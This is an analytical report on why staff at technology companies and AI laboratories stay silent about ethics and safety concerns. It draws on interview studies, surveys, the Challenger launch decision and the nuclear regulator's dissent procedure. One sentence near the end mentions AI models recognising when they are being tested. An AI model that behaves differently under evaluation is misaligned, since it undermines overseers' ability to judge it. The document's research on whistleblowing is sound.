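| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 interviews, plus fieldwork, at companies with over 1,000 employees | Companies risk absorbing ethics into their existing faith in merit, technical fixes and the market | Ordinary staff: all but two interviewees led teams or held senior posts |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 interviews at 19 organisations in late 2019, plus a workshop | Individuals make up for processes their organisations lack | People outside the interviewers' networks |
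| Ali and colleagues | 25 interviews, plus about 40 hours observing talks and events in 2022 | Launch deadlines, performance measures and reorganisations leave individuals to carry the risk | Many of the 150 or more people contacted, some of whom cited non-disclosure agreements |
| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey answers from May to August 2022, and interviews with 21 of those people | Engineers can identify problems but often lack the power to fix them | Engineers with no concerns, and most staff of the largest technology companies |

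These studies can explain how a concern stalls when nobody has forbidden anyone to raise it, but they can't show how common silence is, because the researchers looked for people who already cared about the subject. The people who refused to take part may have had worse experiences than those who agreed, or may only have had stricter lawyers. Even willing interviewees were nervous, and only 11 of Rakova's 26 interviews were recorded.

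### Who carries the risk

Ali's interviewees seldom met open hostility, and engineers and product managers mostly said they were happy to help. But few executives had given ethics staff the authority to change a product before launch, and product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model. Anyone who then found a serious fault had to ask colleagues to miss a deadline that could affect their promotions.

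One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to discover a problem around the time of a launch, "need to be the whistle-blower", and have no protection. He thought it was unreasonable to put this pressure on people who were often too junior to decide whether a product should go ahead.

Eleven of Rakova's 26 interviewees volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on their projects alone. In several companies, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Some of these volunteers had risked their own promotion. Others had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews, which at many technology companies depend on revenue, launches and clicks. One of Metcalf's interviewees said that ethics "never makes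 you money" but can save a lot of it.

Performance measures also affect how much proof a critic needs. An intern in Ali's study, called James, worked at a company that made money by keeping people on its platform. His team wanted to slow some activity on the platform to prevent harm. He said they would have had to show convincingly that the company would lose more money by not slowing the activity. He never saw evidence that strong. Reorganisations also gave him three bosses in three months and broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on in place of formal authority. OpenAI's dissolution of three safety-related teams may have had a similar effect on their members.

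Many of Ali's interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and people of colour. Ayesha, a Black researcher, said that people who had suffered discrimination were often the most committed to the work and felt they had to speak up. She had to stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. Several interviewees mentioned Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. The interviews are good evidence of what staff believed, and such beliefs can cause silence, but they are weaker evidence that companies punish women and people of colour more harshly, since the researchers didn't compare what happened to different people who raised the same concern.

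At Rakova's workshop, several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, the power to stop an AI project without being overruled. Someone like Dave would no longer have to persuade a product manager. But one mistaken person could block a useful product, and an employee who used the veto would still need protection from angry colleagues.

### What gives an engineer the power to refuse

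Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve when they threatened more of the business. One engineer noticed a possible fault in a crane simulation. There had been several well-known crane accidents, so his company investigated and found that someone had entered data incorrectly.

The same engineer later worked on software that decided which properties could get insurance. A client wanted the software to round down the properties' map coordinates, which would have wrongly denied cover to some people. He suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he resigned.

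An engineer at a payday lender objected to the company's whole business but saw no way to say so, because he would have been asking the founders to close it. "It's not really a concern you can raise," he told the researchers. Someone who wants an AI laboratory to stop training more powerful models is in much the same position.

Personal circumstances mattered too. Engineers found it easier to refuse if they had savings, parents who would take them in, or no children. One had just received life insurance money after his father's death. Employees on work visas had much less freedom. An Indian engineer in the United States who lost her job, for example, might have to find another quickly or leave the country. Some people feared that a former employer would ruin their reputation. A director told one contractor in the aid sector that he couldn't fire him, but that the contractor's career there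 was "pretty much over".

Senior engineers could ask to move to another project, so they didn't have to do work they objected to, but the original project continued. One company had a rule that let anyone refuse to work on military software. DeepMind's staff asked for a similar right in 2026.

Quitting or refusing work had mixed results. One consultant, who was the only capable software developer on his project, thought the project probably ended when he left. Another respondent turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to accept the job and do it badly. Several engineers did deliberately work slowly or produce poor software, a form of dissent that gives managers no stated objection to respond to.

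### Why people stay silent without threats

Friendliness at work can also keep people silent. Some of Widder's respondents found it harder to object because they liked their boss. One found it easier after he began working remotely, because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

Older research on ordinary workplaces found the same reluctance. In 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Many feared that people would see them as complainers or troublemakers.

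In 2011, James Detert and Amy Edmondson described the unwritten rules people follow when deciding whether to speak up. These include never embarrassing a boss in public, not going over a boss's head, and not mentioning a problem without solid data or a solution. Employees bring these rules from earlier jobs, so a manager who has never punished anyone may still hear very little. The rule about data could be especially harmful in an AI laboratory, where a researcher may notice a model behaving strangely months before she can explain it.

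Many managers hope to overcome such habits through psychological safety. *Creating psychological safety in the AI era*, by MIT Technology Review Insights, defines this as feeling free to express opinions and take calculated risks without worrying about one's career. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss mistakes and ask for feedback. This doesn't prove that psychological safety caused the openness, because teams that learn well may also become more comfortable.

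In her earlier research on hospital nurses, she expected better-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but they recorded more, apparently because nurses in those teams felt able to report them. A laboratory with few safety reports might therefore have few safety problems, or it might have employees who are afraid to report them. Its executives are poor judges of which is true, because they don't hear from the employees who stay silent. The high levels of psychological safety that MIT Technology Review Insights found in its survey of 500 business leaders are therefore weak evidence of how their staff feel. The survey also covered companies adopting AI, not the laboratories that build it.

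### What newer research adds

OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after Widder's survey closed. The leading laboratories have since grown enormously, and there is little published research from inside them.

The most direct evidence comes from interviews with current and former insiders, quoted in a forum post called *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. Many didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", presumably because asking how to report a problem suggests that you have one. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Earlier researchers found similar patterns elsewhere, but the post comes from a campaign for better policies, which chose quotations that support its case.

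AIWI has also developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what stops people from speaking up and which channels they would use. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it harder to check that they work at a laboratory. AIWI tries to exclude impostors with questions that only insiders could answer. It promises a report but won't compare companies.

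When AIWI asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which didn't name the company.

Concern inside the laboratories was greater than the public cases suggested. In March 2024, two months before Leike resigned from OpenAI, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report on their employees' worries. A co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate".

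Larger surveys say more about opinions and general attitudes than about silence in laboratories:

- O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether public debate and companies' priorities reflected their views. A survey this large can reach people who would never sign an open letter, but holding an opinion is different from voicing it at work.
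- IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 software developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. People don't always do what they predict, though few would invent an answer that makes them look bad.
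- Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that workers with safety concerns stay quiet because they fear for their reputations. That fits the unwritten rule against embarrassing a boss in public. But "AI workers" is a broad term, and someone who installs a chatbot at a bank knows different dangers from someone who trains one.
- Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), which a law firm commissioned, found that a third of more than 1,000 Americans feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. Fear at an AI laboratory would therefore need to be well above that level to suggest an unusual problem.

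Researchers also disagree about how well AI workers can organise. In 2020 Haydn Belfield concluded that activism by the AI community had succeeded partly because its members shared a culture and went to the same conferences. Widder and colleagues objected that his account described the community's most privileged members. None of their interviewees who worked on AI felt part of an organised community, and only two of the 21 mentioned unions. The joint letters and private dinners of 2026 fit Belfield's description better, at least among researchers at the leading laboratories. A contractor who labels data for the same companies may have no access to such a community.

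### The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed seal could kill the crew. The engineers wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch, when hot gas had leaked past a seal.

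NASA's managers challenged the Thiokol engineers' reasoning on a conference call, pointing out that a much warmer flight had also had a leak. Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again, then stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one at Thiokol spoke. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

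Thiokol's engineers had objected clearly, so silence was only part of the problem. Their managers asked them to prove that the launch was dangerous rather than that it was safe. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who gave final approval hadn't known about the engineers' opposition. The company's managers had passed on its new position but not the disagreement behind it.

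Speaking out afterwards also brought penalties. Boisjoly said that colleagues shunned him after he testified to the commission. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had refused to sign the launch recommendation, lost his position after testifying and regained his standing only after members of Congress intervened.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, analysed them and accepted them as tolerable. Each safe return made the next damaged seal look more normal. She called this the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, people mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

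Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, thought she gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. The engineers on the call hadn't come to see the danger as normal, and managers overruled them while NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule. The two explanations can apply to different moments. Years of accepted damage made the engineers' case harder to argue, and on the night of the call managers had the power to reject it.

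Hindsight is a further difficulty, because no one writes books about the many oddities that organisations get used to and that turn out to be harmless. An AI laboratory can't stop work whenever a model surprises it, but it can record what it expected beforehand, so that staff notice when they have started to accept something that would once have alarmed them.

### The nuclear regulator's procedure for dissent

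The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which warned reactor operators about chilling effects, also has a procedure for disagreement among its own staff. An employee who thinks an official technical position is wrong can file a "differing professional opinion" after discussing the concern informally with a supervisor. A small panel reviews the technical argument, and the employee can suggest names for one of its seats. A senior official then gives a written decision, which the employee can appeal. A separate procedure lets staff refuse to endorse a document before it becomes final.

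Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that Diablo Canyon should shut down until its operator proved the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The commission rejected his argument in 2014 and the plant kept running, but it published both his case and its answer, so outsiders could judge them. Staff have no comparable guarantee of publication under OpenAI's reporting policy.

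The evidence that staff trust the procedure is mixed. In 2016 seven of the commission's engineers who were worried about an electrical weakness at most American reactors filed a petition of the kind any member of the public can file. This suggests that they doubted the internal procedure or wanted more publicity than it offered. An internal study completed in 2018 found that some employees who had formally disagreed believed they had suffered for it, for example through worse appraisals. Some of them may have deserved those appraisals, so the finding is better evidence of distrust than of retaliation.

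### What carries over to AI companies

The research on self-censorship probably applies best to AI companies, because the reasons it gives for staying silent don't depend on money. A researcher with several job offers can still dislike contradicting a friend in a meeting. She may also assume that colleagues who say nothing agree with the plan, while they assume the same about her.

The findings about power apply less directly to AI researchers. Their high pay gives them the kind of savings that helped some of Widder's engineers to refuse, but only once they have received the money. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff can be dismissed at any time and could lose lucrative future payouts. A researcher who has already sold millions of dollars in shares can therefore speak much more freely than a new colleague with the same salary and skills. Either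 of them may still be unable to speak freely if she depends on a work visa.

Some researchers also have scarce skills, which give them more leverage than the ethics staff whom Ali and Rakova interviewed had. But those skills didn't keep Korbak, Balesni and Wang from being dismissed.

Secrecy makes several of these problems worse. One of Widder's interviewees used his employer's staff directory to find people who shared his concerns, and another engineer said that finding such a community made her feel more grounded. But a researcher on a restricted project may be forbidden to describe her concern even to a colleague in the same building. Secrecy also makes it easier for managers to pass on a decision without the objections to it, as Thiokol's managers did.

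The normalisation of deviance is harder to apply to AI companies, because NASA's engineers could compare the damaged seals with a design, while AI companies have few agreed limits on how a model may behave. Coxon's matter-of-fact remark about models recognising tests could reflect researchers getting used to a danger, or it could be a sensible description of a well-understood problem.

A laboratory could copy the nuclear regulator's review panel without waiting for a law. It would have to find reviewers who understood the technology but didn't answer to the manager whose decision they were reviewing, and decide whether to delay a launch until they finished. Reviews at the regulator can take months, so a laboratory that didn't wait might not get the panel's findings until millions of people were using the model.
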